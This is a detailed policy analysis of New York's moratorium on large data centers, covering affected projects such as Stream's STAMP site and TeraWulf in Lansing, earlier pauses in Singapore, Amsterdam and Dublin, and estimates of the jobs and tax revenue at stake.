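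Under the new terms, Stream will have paid $21.5 million toward the purchase, including a new $10 million deposit. This is 15% of the site's price, but about 0.1% of the $19.4 billion Axios gives for the whole project. The payment shows Stream is serious about New York, but would not by itself stop the company from leaving.

Stream also agreed to buy a Plug site in Graham, Texas, for up to $76.5 million. The site comes with 164 MW of grid-connection assets, about a third of the power Stream wants at STAMP. RBN Energy dates the announcement to July 13 too, so the purchase is not evidence that the order drove Stream away. It does support the critics' point that developers have other places to build.

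### TeraWulf in Lansing

TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that now develops AI data centers, wants to build on the site of a former coal plant beside Cayuga Lake. Its dispute with local opponents began before the order. In November 2025, WSKG's *Lansing Town Board withdraws moratorium* (2025) reported that the town had dropped its own plan to pause large developments. A month later, the town's Zoning Board of Appeals voted three to two to interpret the zoning code in TeraWulf's favor. According to The Cornell Daily Sun, the board classed the data center as a "general processing facility," a term the code didn't define. The *Verified Petition* (2026) of two opposition groups, FLX Strong and Cayuga Lake Environmental Action Now, asked a court to overturn that decision.

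The Cornell Daily Sun reported that TeraWulf had no approved permits when Hochul signed the order and that the town's Planning Board had found its plans incomplete in April. *TeraWulf Data Center, Charles County, MD*, by Nature Forward, an advocacy group critical of the company, adds that TeraWulf had applied to DEC to withdraw more than a million gallons of water a day. The order pauses discretionary water permits, so it probably affects the project. But FLX Strong wrote in a November 19 press release, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026), that it was unclear whether the moratorium would affect the project.

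The Town Board became a bigger obstacle during the fall. In late September, a majority of the board signaled that they no longer wanted to regulate data centers and might ban them instead, according to *Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point* (2026). On November 18, the board voted 3–2 to prohibit data centers and cryptocurrency mines, with Town Supervisor Ruth Groff, Deputy Supervisor Joseph Wetmore and Councilperson Laurie Hemmings in favor.

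Lansing's 3–2 vote for a data center ban may not be enough to pass it. *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026) explains that a zoning change in a New York town normally needs a simple majority, but needs three-quarters of the board (four of five votes in Lansing) if the owners of at least 20% of the land in the proposed change sign a valid protest. Because the threshold is based on land area, a few large landowners can meet it. A TeraWulf representative delivered a protest the day before the vote and said its signers owned more than 20% of the affected land. The town was still checking the petition when the board voted, and *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) described the outcome as undecided on December 2.

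The two members who voted against the ban, Judy Drake and Christine Montague, preferred a temporary pause and more work on regulations, and didn't support letting TeraWulf build right away. Hemmings, who voted for the ban, wanted to wait for more information and for state rules. The state's unfinished work may therefore have made the town more cautious. But without the moratorium, Lansing would probably have had no state rules to wait for, and the local opposition would have been just as strong.

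TeraWulf has responded with legal action and a new design. On November 3, it went to court over the town's handling of public records requests and alleged that officials had broken the state's open meetings law, according to *TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026). It has also threatened to sue over the ban. Its chief executive, Paul Prager, argued that the company had spent heavily under the existing rules and deserved a decision on the merits.

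The new design has one building instead of four and cuts the building area by about 42%. TeraWulf says the air-cooled system would not draw lake water for routine cooling. This could make the water permit unnecessary, leaving fewer permits for the order to delay. The project might still need other state permits, because FLX Strong says the earlier plans included a power line through wetlands and six diesel generators.

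The company plans to submit updated plans and technical studies in February 2027. It was still redesigning the project in November, so the state moratorium has probably not delayed it much so far. If the town's ban takes effect, the project will remain blocked even if the state lifts its moratorium.

TeraWulf is also growing in other states. tEDmag's *TeraWulf Acquires Brownfield Sites in Kentucky and Maryland* describes purchases the company made before the order, including a Kentucky site with about 480 MW of available power. Federal regulators did not approve the Maryland purchase until July 29, two weeks after Hochul signed the order. TeraWulf's *Our Sites* lists another Kentucky project, with a planned capacity of 800 MW, alongside the one in Lansing. Like Stream, TeraWulf was expanding in several states before the moratorium began and has kept working on its New York project.

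### Vulcan on Seneca Lake

Greenidge Generation runs a bitcoin mine and a fossil-fuel power plant on Seneca Lake. Ten days after the order, its shares began trading under a new name, Vulcan Infrastructure and Power. *Upstate NY crypto mine seeks to become data center* (Misdary, 2026) reported that Vulcan planned to start developing the site as a data center immediately and had asked for 200 MW of additional power from the grid. The existing mine has a capacity of 107 MW.

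DEC would not say whether the moratorium applied to the conversion, and said it had received no new application for the change of use. The order covers the "construction or expansion" of data centers, so adding 200 MW would very likely count. It is less clear whether replacing bitcoin machines with AI servers in an existing building would.

The answer might depend on whether the bitcoin mine already counts as a data center under the order. If it does, replacing the machines might not be construction or expansion. But Rockland County Business Journal's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* describes the order as covering facilities that provide storage, computing or content delivery to third parties. On that reading, a company mining bitcoin for itself would not have a data center until it began renting out its computers, so the conversion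 could create a new one.

Even without the order, Vulcan would need a grid connection and almost certainly more money than the nearly $40 million it had raised. It reported revenue of $15.2 million for 2025, down 25% from the year before. At the cost per megawatt that Axios' figure implies for STAMP, 200 MW would cost almost $8 billion. Vulcan's share might be far smaller, because a tenant could pay for the computers and the site already has some infrastructure.

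### DataBank in Orangetown

DataBank, which already runs a data center in Orangetown, north of New York City, wants to add a 15 MW second phase. Its lawyer, Lino Sciarretta, told the Rockland County Business Journal that both phases together would stay below 50 MW and that the order therefore didn't apply. DataBank had proposed the expansion before Hochul set the threshold, so it didn't shrink the project to avoid the moratorium.

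DataBank's proposal was below the state threshold and therefore exempt from the order, but the local Planning Board slowed it. The week before the order, after months of public opposition, the board voted unanimously to require a deeper environmental review. Orangetown was also considering its own moratorium, although that would not have affected the proposal.

### Whether any developer has left or downsized

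As of early December, reporters covering these projects had not identified any developer that left New York and cited the moratorium as the reason. They also had not identified any that cut a project below 50 MW to avoid the order, which the lawyer Brent Gilfedder had predicted developers would do. Reporters focus on disputed sites, so they could have missed a developer dropping a less controversial project.

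Gilfedder compared downsizing to apartment developers stopping at 99 units to avoid the wage requirements of a state tax incentive. The comparison makes sense for a data center slightly above the threshold. A developer who cut a 60 MW project to 49 MW would give up 18% of its capacity and might save a year.

Most of New York's planned capacity is in projects so large that cutting them to 49 MW would be unattractive. A project of the average planned size, 392 MW, would lose 87% of its capacity. Splitting a large campus into several 49 MW buildings would not help, because the order counts facilities on the same or adjoining sites together. Making a building smaller may not reduce its power use enough either. TeraWulf cut its building area by 42% but still plans to use up to about 300 MW.

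Developers also had reasons to wait before downsizing. The Act was undecided and an election was coming in November, so a developer who redesigned a project in August could have given up capacity unnecessarily.

For similar reasons, five months is too short to test the relocation argument. A developer still waiting for grid studies could keep its place in the queue and decide whether to leave once the state had published its new rules. Some of the losses critics predicted would never be reported, because a company that decides not to look for a site in New York has no project to cancel.

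Some developers will withdraw from the queue whatever the state does. NYISO's forecast, made before the moratorium, implies that between a third and three-fifths of the megawatts waiting in July 2025 would not be on the system by 2035. To show that the order drove developers out, critics would need evidence of more withdrawals than usual among projects above 50 MW, preferably compared with smaller projects or neighboring states.

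Stream's decision may come sooner. If it abandons STAMP before the March 31 deadline, cites the moratorium and builds the same capacity in Texas, critics will have a clear example of relocation. If it completes the purchase while DEC is still holding permits, it will have spent $142 million on a New York site without knowing when it can build there.

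## What earlier pauses and bans did to investment

Singapore and Amsterdam both stopped new data center projects in 2019, Ireland limited grid connections around Dublin from 2021, and New York paused permits for some cryptocurrency mines in 2022. Singapore and Amsterdam lost investment to other places for years after they reopened, but both kept tight limits on data centers after the pause, so the pause alone doesn't explain the loss.

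| Place | What the government stopped | Dates | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | New data centers on state land | 2019 to 2022 | Competitions for small amounts of new capacity |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | New data centers in the two municipalities | July 2019 to mid-2020 | Designated areas, efficiency standards and growth limits |
| Dublin | Most new grid connections for data centers | November 2021 to December 2025 | Data centers must bring their own generation |
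| New York | Air permits for fossil-fuel plants that power cryptocurrency mines on site | November 2022 to November 2024 | The pause expired; a draft study followed in 2025 |

### Singapore and Johor

In 2019, Singapore's government told the industry about its pause. It stopped both the release of state land for data centers and their development on existing state land, according to the trade ministry's answer to a parliamentary question, *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (MTI, 2021). The ministry was reacting to rapid growth. In five years, the government had approved 768 MW of data center computing capacity on industrial state land, up from 307 MW in the previous five years.

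Singapore's pause ended in 2022, when two government agencies invited companies to compete for new capacity on July 20, according to IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application* (2022). The agencies received more than 20 proposals and awarded a total of about 80 MW to four operators, according to the Economic Development Board's (EDB) *Four data centre proposals selected* (2023). A second competition also drew more than 20 proposals. In August 2026, EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected* (2026) announced 200 MW for four operators, each of which must get at least half its power from green sources. The agencies will review the need for a third competition in 18 to 24 months.

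Singapore has awarded 280 MW through these competitions in the seven years since the pause began, or about 40 MW a year, compared with the more than 150 MW a year it had been approving before.

Construction slowed much less at first. Singapore had about 1,000 MW of data centers in 2021, according to MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022), and more than 1,400 MW by February 2026, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). The first competition can account for at most 80 MW of that increase. Most of the rest probably came from projects that the government had approved before the pause.

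Meanwhile, data centers spread across Johor, the Malaysian state just over the border from Singapore. Johor had 10 MW at the start of 2021. By mid-2026 it had 1,110 MW operating and 602 MW under construction, according to Cushman & Wakefield's *Asia Pacific’s Data Centre Development Pipeline Reaches Record 26.5GW in H1 2026* (2026). AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) describes Johor as the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's moratorium and values the benefit at US$35 billion. Some projects also went to the Indonesian island of Batam, according to The Star's *Singapore unlikely to draw large data centre investments* (2024).

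Johor's growth is the best evidence for the critics' argument, but its timing complicates the case. Fulcrum's *Data Centres, Energy Demand and Sustainability* repeats a Johor state committee's figure of 1.3 GW of capacity by November 2024. Its own table shows only 397 MW operating in 2024 and another 899 MW in the pipeline, so the committee seems to have counted unfinished projects. Almost two-thirds of Johor's present capacity therefore opened after 2024. Since a data center takes about two years to build, companies probably committed to much of it after Singapore had lifted its pause.

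Johor also had its own attractions. Fulcrum lists cheap and available land, power and water, growing demand for AI, and a fast-track scheme that the Malaysian utility launched in 2023, which cut the wait for a grid connection from 36–48 months to 12. *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (Chai, 2026) traces the growth to AI demand and a series of Malaysian policy measures, and puts investment in the whole country at more than $34 billion. AsiaOne, which gives a figure of US$35 billion, therefore seems to credit Singapore's moratorium with nearly all of Malaysia's boom.

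White & Case's *What is propelling Malaysia's data centre boom?* argues that Johor captured growth that would otherwise have stayed in Singapore. Some of it surely would have, but Singapore is a small island with little spare land and could hardly have housed it all. Johor now has more data center capacity than Singapore had in 2021.

Singapore's experience also suggests that investors can come back after a government turns them down. Companies submitted more than 20 proposals each time the government offered capacity, and it admitted only a few of them. Existing data centers were over 95% full in the first half of 2026, according to a Fitch Ratings commentary in Business Today's *Singapore’s Capacity Constraints Steer Data Centre Growth In Malaysia* (2026). Fitch expected much of the demand left unmet by the second competition to go to Johor.

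New York might not attract data centers as strongly as Singapore does. Singapore is a regional business hub, and many data center customers there want computers nearby. The largest New York proposals are upstate AI campuses, whose tenants can more easily choose another state.

### Amsterdam

On July 12, 2019, Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer announced an immediate halt to new data centers because they wanted more control over the use of scarce land. The halt was to last a year and didn't affect pending projects or nearby towns, according to *The impact of the temporary halt of new data centers* by the Dutch Data Center Association, the industry's trade body.

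Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer reopened to data centers in 2020, in eight designated areas. They assumed annual growth of 67 megavolt-amperes (MVA) in Amsterdam and 70 MVA in Haarlemmermeer, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *The future of data centers in the Amsterdam Metropolitan Area*. One MVA is roughly a megawatt of grid capacity.

Amsterdam's data center market kept growing after the halt. Operators in the area added 51 MW in 2020, and the property company CBRE expected a record 71 MW in 2021, according to the Dutch Data Center Association's *Two years after the Amsterdam moratorium* (2021). Much of this was probably work already underway when the halt began.

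Amsterdam's later growth was weak even though the industry was booming. DCD's *The ongoing impact of Amsterdam's data center moratorium* reported that the market added 62 MW in 2023, the least of Europe's five main markets, and nothing in the first quarter of 2024. In 2019 Amsterdam had been Europe's largest market, with 605 MW to London's 559 MW, according to a planning study by Buck Consultants International and CE Delft (2020) that included a hyperscale campus outside the city. CBRE ranked it third in 2024 and expected Paris to overtake it.

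The growth limits of 2020 don't explain this. Together they allowed 137 MVA a year, more than twice what the market added in 2023. Stijn Grove, head of the trade body, had said the limits would effectively not restrain growth at all, according to Computer Weekly's *Amsterdam to open environmental talks with datacentres*.

One likelier cause is a shortage of power. The planning study found in 2020 that electricity for additional data centers in the Amsterdam region was already very limited. Another is that Dutch authorities kept adding restrictions. The national government banned new data centers of at least 70 MW or more than 10 hectares in most of the country, and the two municipalities added new limits in December 2023. Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch data center market* notes that the national ban exempted existing and already permitted data centers. Hyperscalers accounted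 for 85% to 90% of new capacity in a typical quarter, according to CBRE's Andrew Jay, so a ban on their largest projects excluded Amsterdam from most of the boom.

The halt may also have deterred investment by damaging Amsterdam's reputation. Edgar van Essen, who runs a local data center company, told DCD that Americans who saw the headline "Amsterdam is closed" would move on to another city. He said the halt covered less than 20% of Amsterdam. He almost certainly did not mean 20% of its data centers, because Computer Weekly reports that the two municipalities held 60% of the Netherlands' data centers.

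In 2021 the trade body wrote that the industry had benefited from clear rules and that interest in the Dutch market had returned quickly. In its 2024 market report, it instead blamed the moratorium for a sharp fall in international demand, which it said had moved elsewhere in Europe. The association promotes the Dutch market and also lobbies against new limits, so it has reasons to give both accounts. The slow growth since 2021 fits the later account better, but the effect of the one-year halt can't be separated from that of everything that followed.

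Some of the displaced investment stayed in the Netherlands. In 2021, more than a third of the country's planned data center space was outside the Amsterdam region. New York's order covers the whole state, so developers who relocate to avoid it must leave the state.

### Dublin

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed grid operators to offer data centers connections only where doing so was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. Ireland never officially declared a moratorium, and the CRU considered one inappropriate, but *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, by the Irish law firm William Fry, concludes that the CRU's criteria created one in practice.

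The CRU took four years to replace them. Its new policy, published on December 12, 2025, applies to all new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) explains that a data center above 10 MVA must be able to provide generation on or near its site that can run whenever the grid needs it. It must also support new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its annual demand. The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that grid operators must also consider whether the site is in an area short of power.

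Ireland's data centers kept growing in the meantime. They used about 22% of the country's electricity when the CRU made its decision, according to Philip Lee's *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, and 23% in 2025, according to Tech Brew. In CBRE's figures for 2023, London added 82 MW and only Amsterdam added less, so Dublin added at least 82 MW. Dublin thus added more capacity that year under its connection limits than Amsterdam did three years after lifting its pause.

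Dublin probably managed this because companies could finish projects that already had connections and fill half-empty buildings with servers. Companies in New York can do much less of either, because the state's existing data centers are small and few of the large proposals had started construction by July.

Hochul has suggested a similar rule, which would be harder to apply in New York. A developer in Ireland can meet the generation requirement with a gas plant. But New York has rejected several gas projects on climate grounds, as Judge (2026) points out in *New York's data center pause may set a global precedent*, written for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers.

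### New York's cryptocurrency moratorium

Hochul had signed another first-in-the-nation moratorium before the order. From November 2022, New York stopped issuing new and renewed air permits for fossil-fuel power plants that supplied proof-of-work cryptocurrency mines, as Fortune's *New York bans new crypto mining power plants* (2022) reported. These mines earn coins by running computers that compete to solve puzzles, which takes a lot of electricity. The pause lasted two years and covered only mines with their own fossil-fuel supply, so miners could still buy electricity from the grid.

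The industry warned that companies would leave for other states, according to Blockworks' *New York Passes Bill Restricting Carbon-fueled Crypto Mining Operations*. It is hard to check whether they did, because miners do not have to report their electricity use. DEC could identify only 11 operations in the state with relevant public information, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cryptic No More* (2025). The law's best-known target, Vulcan's Greenidge plant on Seneca Lake, stayed and still had more than 20,000 computers running in July 2026, Misdary reported.

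The cryptomining moratorium is useful mainly as a precedent for how long the state takes to finish a study. The law required the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) to complete a generic environmental impact statement on cryptocurrency mining by November 22, 2023. Earthjustice complained in *New York State Cryptomining Moratorium Expires in One Month* (2024) that the study was still missing 11 months after that deadline. DEC did not publish a draft until 2025 and was still taking comments that September. The draft listed options ranging from disclosure of energy sources to an outright ban, so miners still did not know what rules to expect.

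Miners did not have to wait for the study because the mining pause expired on a fixed date. The data center order has no such date, so the pace of its study matters more. DEC took more than two and a half years to produce its draft of the mining study. At that pace, the data center moratorium would last into 2029.

DPS will probably be faster than DEC was, since the governor has estimated one year and many more companies are waiting for the result. DEC had less reason to hurry because the cryptocurrency moratorium would end whether or not it finished its study. Still, lenders who check the state's record will see that DEC's GEIS missed its legal deadline by well over a year.

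### Fracking, nuclear power and Europe

The R Street Institute's *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America* compares the moratorium with three older policies. The first is New York's ban on fracking, which the institute says left the state poorer and more dependent on neighboring states for energy. It says a data center ban could do the same for computing.

New York has only paused data centers, but its permanent ban on fracking also began as a pause. The state stopped issuing permits for high-volume fracking in 2008 while the Department of Environmental Conservation worked on a generic environmental impact statement, and formally prohibited it in 2015. This history makes the comparison between fracking and data centers stronger than the R Street Institute's short account suggests. But the data center order directs agencies to work out how data centers should connect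 to the grid and what they should pay, which would make little sense if the state meant to ban them.

The comparison also fails because gas deposits can't move. If a company drills in Pennsylvania instead, New York's gas stays in the ground, where another company could extract it if the state lifted its ban. A data center that goes to Pennsylvania takes its tenant with it, so the loss of a single project could be more permanent than it was with fracking. New York can still compete for later projects, because demand for computing is growing and data centers can go wherever there is land and power.

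New Yorkers can also use data centers in another state without a pipeline. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where the world's data centers could go if companies could freely move computing to places with available power. This could free more than 95% of the capacity held up by grid connections. Cutting the acceptable delay for users from 100 milliseconds to 50 would raise the remaining held-up capacity by only about 3%. These results support the R Street Institute's warning that developers can leave, but they make its suggestion that New Yorkers might get worse digital services seem unlikely for most uses.

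The institute's second comparison is with nuclear power, where it argues that federal and state over-regulation has hampered the industry for half a century. The industry's problems did not result from a one-year pause. Regulation raised the cost of reactors, but so did construction overruns and high interest rates, and reactors later lost many customers to cheap natural gas.

The history of nuclear power is a better guide to the risk from permanent rules. If New York combines a grid fund, community payments and strict environmental standards, it could lift the moratorium and still attract few data centers. It could also reverse course later, as it has on nuclear power. Judge reports that the state has directed NYPA to build 1 GW of advanced nuclear capacity and plans another 4 to 5 GW. A reversal would be faster with data centers because they are much quicker to build than reactors.

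The third comparison is with European technology policy. The R Street Institute quotes the European Commission as saying that Europe depends heavily on outside suppliers for core digital technologies, and the institute blames over-regulation. The quoted statement does not give that cause. It also concerns who supplies the technology, not where the computers are. An American company that opens a data center in Frankfurt adds computing capacity in Europe but leaves Europe just as dependent on foreign suppliers.

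EU-wide regulation can't explain why Amsterdam fell behind Frankfurt, Paris and Dublin, because all four cities are in the EU. The European Commission now aims to triple data center capacity, though *The Case for a Temporary Moratorium on Large Data Centers in Europe* (Thorne, Gomez Delgado et al., 2026) argues that it has not justified this goal. Comparing the four cities is more useful for predicting the effects of a construction pause than looking at Europe's technology rules as a whole.

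### Why some losses lasted

The length of a pause matters, but less than the critics' argument implies. Amsterdam's halt lasted about a year, but operators added only slightly more capacity in 2023, three years after it ended, than in 2020. A longer pause is harder to wait out. Judge reports that a developer canceled a 1 GW campus in New York's Hudson Valley after the town of East Fishkill imposed a three-year moratorium. That project was in trouble because of the town, but a three-year state moratorium could have the same effect on other developers.

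Investment depended more on how much building a government allowed afterward and whether developers could predict it. In the Dutch trade body's survey, the share of participants who named complying with laws and regulations as a key challenge fell from 30% in 2020 to 14% a year later, once the new rules were in place. Singapore also told companies what it wanted, but offered so little capacity that most of them had to build elsewhere. Clear rules would help New York only if they let developers build at the size they want.

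Singapore's losses were larger and lasted longer because Johor offered land and power within easy reach of the same customers. Johor kept its lead after Singapore reopened. Its operating capacity grew 53% in 2025, compared with 6% to 8% in mature markets such as Singapore and Hong Kong, according to PRC Magazine's *APAC Data Centre Investment Hits Record US$11.6 Billion*. Developers have several possible alternatives to New York, including Pennsylvania, Virginia and Texas.

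But places that attract diverted investment can later add restrictions of their own. Johor has banned the most water-intensive data centers and now expects new projects to show where their electricity will come from. An analyst at the property company Savills told Reuters that investment may start moving to other countries and that interest in Thailand had already grown. In the United States, more than 100 local governments have imposed moratoriums, according to Judge. He also reports that in August 2026, when New York had its own pause in place, Governor Abbott directed Texas regulators to pause approvals for new data centers seeking grid connections until they had audited every application.

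Power was already scarce in Amsterdam and Dublin, so some of the projects that critics say a pause stopped could not have connected to the grid anyway. The same may be true in New York, where Judge calculates that the 12 GW in the queue equals about 30% of the grid's existing capacity. If the state lifts the moratorium without adding power, many of those developers will still have to wait or build elsewhere.

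## Jobs, tax revenue and land sales

Critics of the moratorium say New York loses jobs, tax revenue and payments to landowners whenever a project leaves the state. Fox Business' *New York becomes first state to freeze new AI data centers*, published the day Hochul signed the order, attributed all three points to unnamed critics who had "long warned" of such losses. It quoted only one critic, Dan Diorio, who runs state policy for the Data Center Coalition and had told Data Center Knowledge that the moratorium would "ensure that those investments, jobs and economic activity flow elsewhere." The coalition did not immediately respond to Fox Business' request for comment.

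The article relied on a trade group's prediction and one example, a land sale in Pennsylvania. It did not estimate how many jobs or how much tax revenue New York would lose. President Trump made the same prediction a day later, calling the taxes and jobs "LIQUID GOLD" that would go to other states, according to WSHU's *Hochul pushes back as Trump blasts her data center moratorium*. Hochul replied that companies would come back to New York once the rules were clear, but "on our terms."

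### What unions and contractors expect to lose

Any job losses would affect construction workers first. Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, said a moratorium "kills good-paying union jobs," according to Washington Free Beacon's *Hochul's Halt of Data Center Construction in New York*. Marc Herbst, executive director of the Long Island Contractors' Association, told WSHU that "real work disappears" for the crews who build the roads and power lines that data centers need. His association hoped the pause would be brief. Justin Wilcox of Upstate United, a business group, also warned about losing skilled jobs but acknowledged that developers were far more likely to approach Virginia or Texas than New York.

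None of the three gave a number, but NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies that opposes the Act, did. Its *New York's Data Center Moratorium Would Shut Out the Communities* says a typical data center brings $750 million in initial investment, nearly 1,800 construction jobs and 300 permanent jobs, at about twice the local average wage. It gives no source for these figures.

The construction figure is plausible. In *Data Centers in Virginia*, the state's legislative auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), reports that companies said about 1,500 people work on a site at the height of construction.

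The figure of 300 permanent jobs looks too high for a $750 million project. JLARC heard that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors such as electricians and security guards. *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, by Bahar and Wright, reports that Meta's campus in Sarpy County, Nebraska, has more than 300 operations jobs but cost more than $2.5 billion.

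The watchdog group Reinvent Albany counted 298 full-time-equivalent jobs at 11 data centers in Rockland County, New York, including ones for JPMorgan Chase and Bloomberg (Khalifeh, 2026, *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says*). That is an average of about 27 jobs each, while NetChoice expects slightly more than 298 from a single data center.

NetChoice's ratio of jobs to dollars also overstates employment at the largest projects. Stream's $19.4 billion plan in Genesee County would cost as much as 26 of NetChoice's typical data centers, so by that ratio it would create almost 7,800 permanent jobs. At JLARC's ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet, Stream's 2.2 million square feet would need about 440 workers. Much of the money in a data center goes into computers, and more expensive computers don't need many more people to look after them.

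### How JLARC reached 74,000 jobs

The best-known employment figure in the national debate is JLARC's estimate that data centers support 74,000 jobs in Virginia. It includes many people who never set foot in a data center. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) explains the standard method, which adds up three kinds of jobs:

- Direct jobs are those of the people who build or run the data center.
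- Indirect jobs are at its suppliers, such as a company that makes cooling equipment.
- Induced jobs exist because all these workers spend their wages, for example in restaurants and shops.

JLARC commissioned its estimate from researchers at the University of Virginia. They started with the spending that data center companies reported for fiscal years 2021 through 2023, and adjusted the total to account for companies that don't claim Virginia's tax exemption. They used IMPLAN, a commercial model of how industries buy from each other, to convert an average year's spending into jobs.

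Equipment accounts for 68% of the industry's capital spending, and most of it comes from out-of-state companies, so much of the money doesn't support jobs in Virginia. Construction accounts for only about 20%, but most of that money probably goes to Virginia businesses, which is why the estimate depends so heavily on construction.

| Jobs supported in an average year | Construction phase | Operations | Total |
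|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 35,000 | 4,400 | 39,400 |
| Indirect and induced | 24,000 | 10,600 | 34,600 |
| Total | 59,000 | 15,000 | 74,000 |

About 80% of the jobs come from the construction phase. The 35,000 direct jobs in that phase include 28,000 in construction and 7,000 in making or installing computer equipment. The count of 4,400 direct operations jobs excludes contractors who work full-time at a data center. JLARC put the permanent workforce, including those contractors, at more than 8,000 in Virginia, which had about 340 data center buildings in 2024.

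A data center building takes 12 to 18 months to construct, so Virginia keeps its 59,000 construction-phase jobs only if companies keep starting new ones. They have done so for years, and many workers move from one data center to the next within Virginia. An electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that its apprenticeship program had grown from 300 to 500 people per course because of data centers.

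The unions' best argument is probably that a steady series of data center projects can support an electrician's career, while a single project provides a year or so of work. New York had no such series before the moratorium, but its planned data centers might have started one.

More recent figures for Virginia are higher than JLARC's. NVTC (2026), a Northern Virginia technology trade group, says data centers supported more than 112,000 direct, indirect and induced jobs in 2025. Some of the difference must be real growth, since JLARC warned that its averages probably understated the industry's impact in later years.

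Both numbers are gross figures, so they count every job connected to data centers, including those of people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The Ball State University economist Michael Hicks criticizes such models for this in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*.

The models treat every data center job as new to the region. If an electrician leaves a hospital project to work on a data center, the models add the data center job without subtracting the hospital one.

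### What happened to local employment

Economists can better estimate the net effect by comparing places that got a data center with similar places that didn't. This is difficult because developers choose places with good power, land and fiber connections, and those places may have been growing faster anyway.

Four recent studies handle the problem differently. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* summarizes research by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, whose comparison group was 52 projects that developers announced and then canceled. *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* (Alvarez, Argente and colleagues, 2026) predicts each county's data center growth from its distance to older fiber lines, its college-educated urban population in 1980 and the industry's growth abroad. This helps exclude growth that happened because the county was already booming. Georgia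 Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* describes Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng's study of data center openings. Hicks studied Texas counties.

| Study | Effect on local jobs | Effect on wages |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | About 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county | None |
| Alvarez and colleagues | Total employment rose; construction gains were strongest early on | Total wages in the county rose |
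| Georgia Tech | Up about 3.5% on average; no measurable gain in rural counties | Up 5% on average |
| Hicks | No clear net gain in the information sector; about 195 building jobs per data center | Not estimated |

The Brookings comparison is the most relevant to New York because critics fear that projects will be canceled. Its estimate of 100 to 200 jobs is below NetChoice's 300. An earlier version compared data center counties with about 3,000 others and found that total private employment rose 4% to 5% and wages rose 3% to 4%. The wage gain disappeared when Bahar and Wright expanded their sample and revised the results. The current result is recent and may change again.

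Alvarez and colleagues suggest that their estimates differ from Yue and Zeng's partly because of their method, since data centers tend to open in places that were already likely to grow. But their data end in 2020, before the AI boom, and most data centers then were far smaller than the ones developers now propose for New York.

Hicks estimated that each data center added 153 data processing jobs, but the uncertainty was too large to distinguish that from zero. This doesn't prove that data centers add no jobs. He found a clear gain of about 195 jobs in nonresidential building, far fewer than the 1,500 workers on a busy site. Some of the gap may be because his sample includes small data centers, and some because workers come from other projects or counties.

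The rural result matters most for upstate New York. Yue and Zeng found that metropolitan counties got most of the gains because they already had the contractors, suppliers and skilled workers data centers need. Rural counties had to bring in many of these from outside, although unemployment there fell slightly. Genesee County, where Stream wants to build, is largely rural, so more of the work on its site might go to people from Buffalo and Rochester. In that case, the state could gain jobs that the county did not.

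### What one lost project would cost

A calculation with NetChoice's figures shows how much the job losses depend on whether a project leaves New York or is only delayed. It counts job-years, where one job-year is one person working for one year. Suppose 1,800 people work for two years to build a data center, and 300 people then run it for 20 years.

- Construction provides 1,800 × 2 = 3,600 job-years.
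- Operation provides 300 × 20 = 6,000 job-years.
- The total is 9,600 job-years.

New York loses all 9,600 if the developer builds in Pennsylvania instead, but if the developer builds in New York a year late, the state still gets them a year later.

A delay can still hurt people. A pipefitter who needs work in 2027 may not be able to wait for a job that starts in 2028, and may move to another state. But few of New York's large projects were ready for workers in July, since almost none had started construction. Data centers are also a small part of the building industry. Nationally, they made up 8% of private nonresidential construction spending in May 2026, according to the contractors' association AGC.

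The expected loss is total job-years multiplied by how much the moratorium raises the chance that New York never gets the project. The next table shows this calculation for NetChoice's figures and for JLARC's. JLARC's figures of 1,500 construction workers and 50 permanent ones give 4,000 job-years over the same period.

| Added chance that New York loses the project | Expected loss, NetChoice's figures | Expected loss, JLARC's figures |
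|---|---|---|
| None, only a delay | 0 job-years | 0 job-years |
| 10 percentage points | 960 | 400 |
| 20 percentage points | 1,920 | 800 |
| 50 percentage points | 4,800 | 2,000 |
| 100 percentage points | 9,600 | 4,000 |

Many proposals would have failed anyway, so the moratorium's effect depends on how much it raises the chance of losing a project. If a project had a 50% chance of going ahead before the order and has a 40% chance now, the moratorium has reduced expected employment by 960 job-years on NetChoice's figures. Diorio's statement that the investments "will" go elsewhere corresponds to the bottom row and applies only to projects that were otherwise certain.

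Nobody knows which row applies to New York. DC Byte's *What New York's Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* says operators who need the state's customers and network connections are unlikely to move because of a one-year pause. This prediction is less reassuring for the large AI campuses upstate.

Both columns probably overstate the loss, because they are based on a full construction workforce for two years, longer than JLARC's 12 to 18 months, and don't account for other work that people would find. But they also leave out suppliers and local businesses, which JLARC's method would add.

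### Tax revenue

Data centers provided 31% of local tax revenue in Loudoun County, Virginia, in fiscal year 2023 and 7% in neighboring Prince William County. Both counties used the money to lower their property tax rates, according to JLARC, and Mecklenburg County used its data center revenue to build schools. Data centers also cost local governments little, because their small workforces add little demand for roads and schools.

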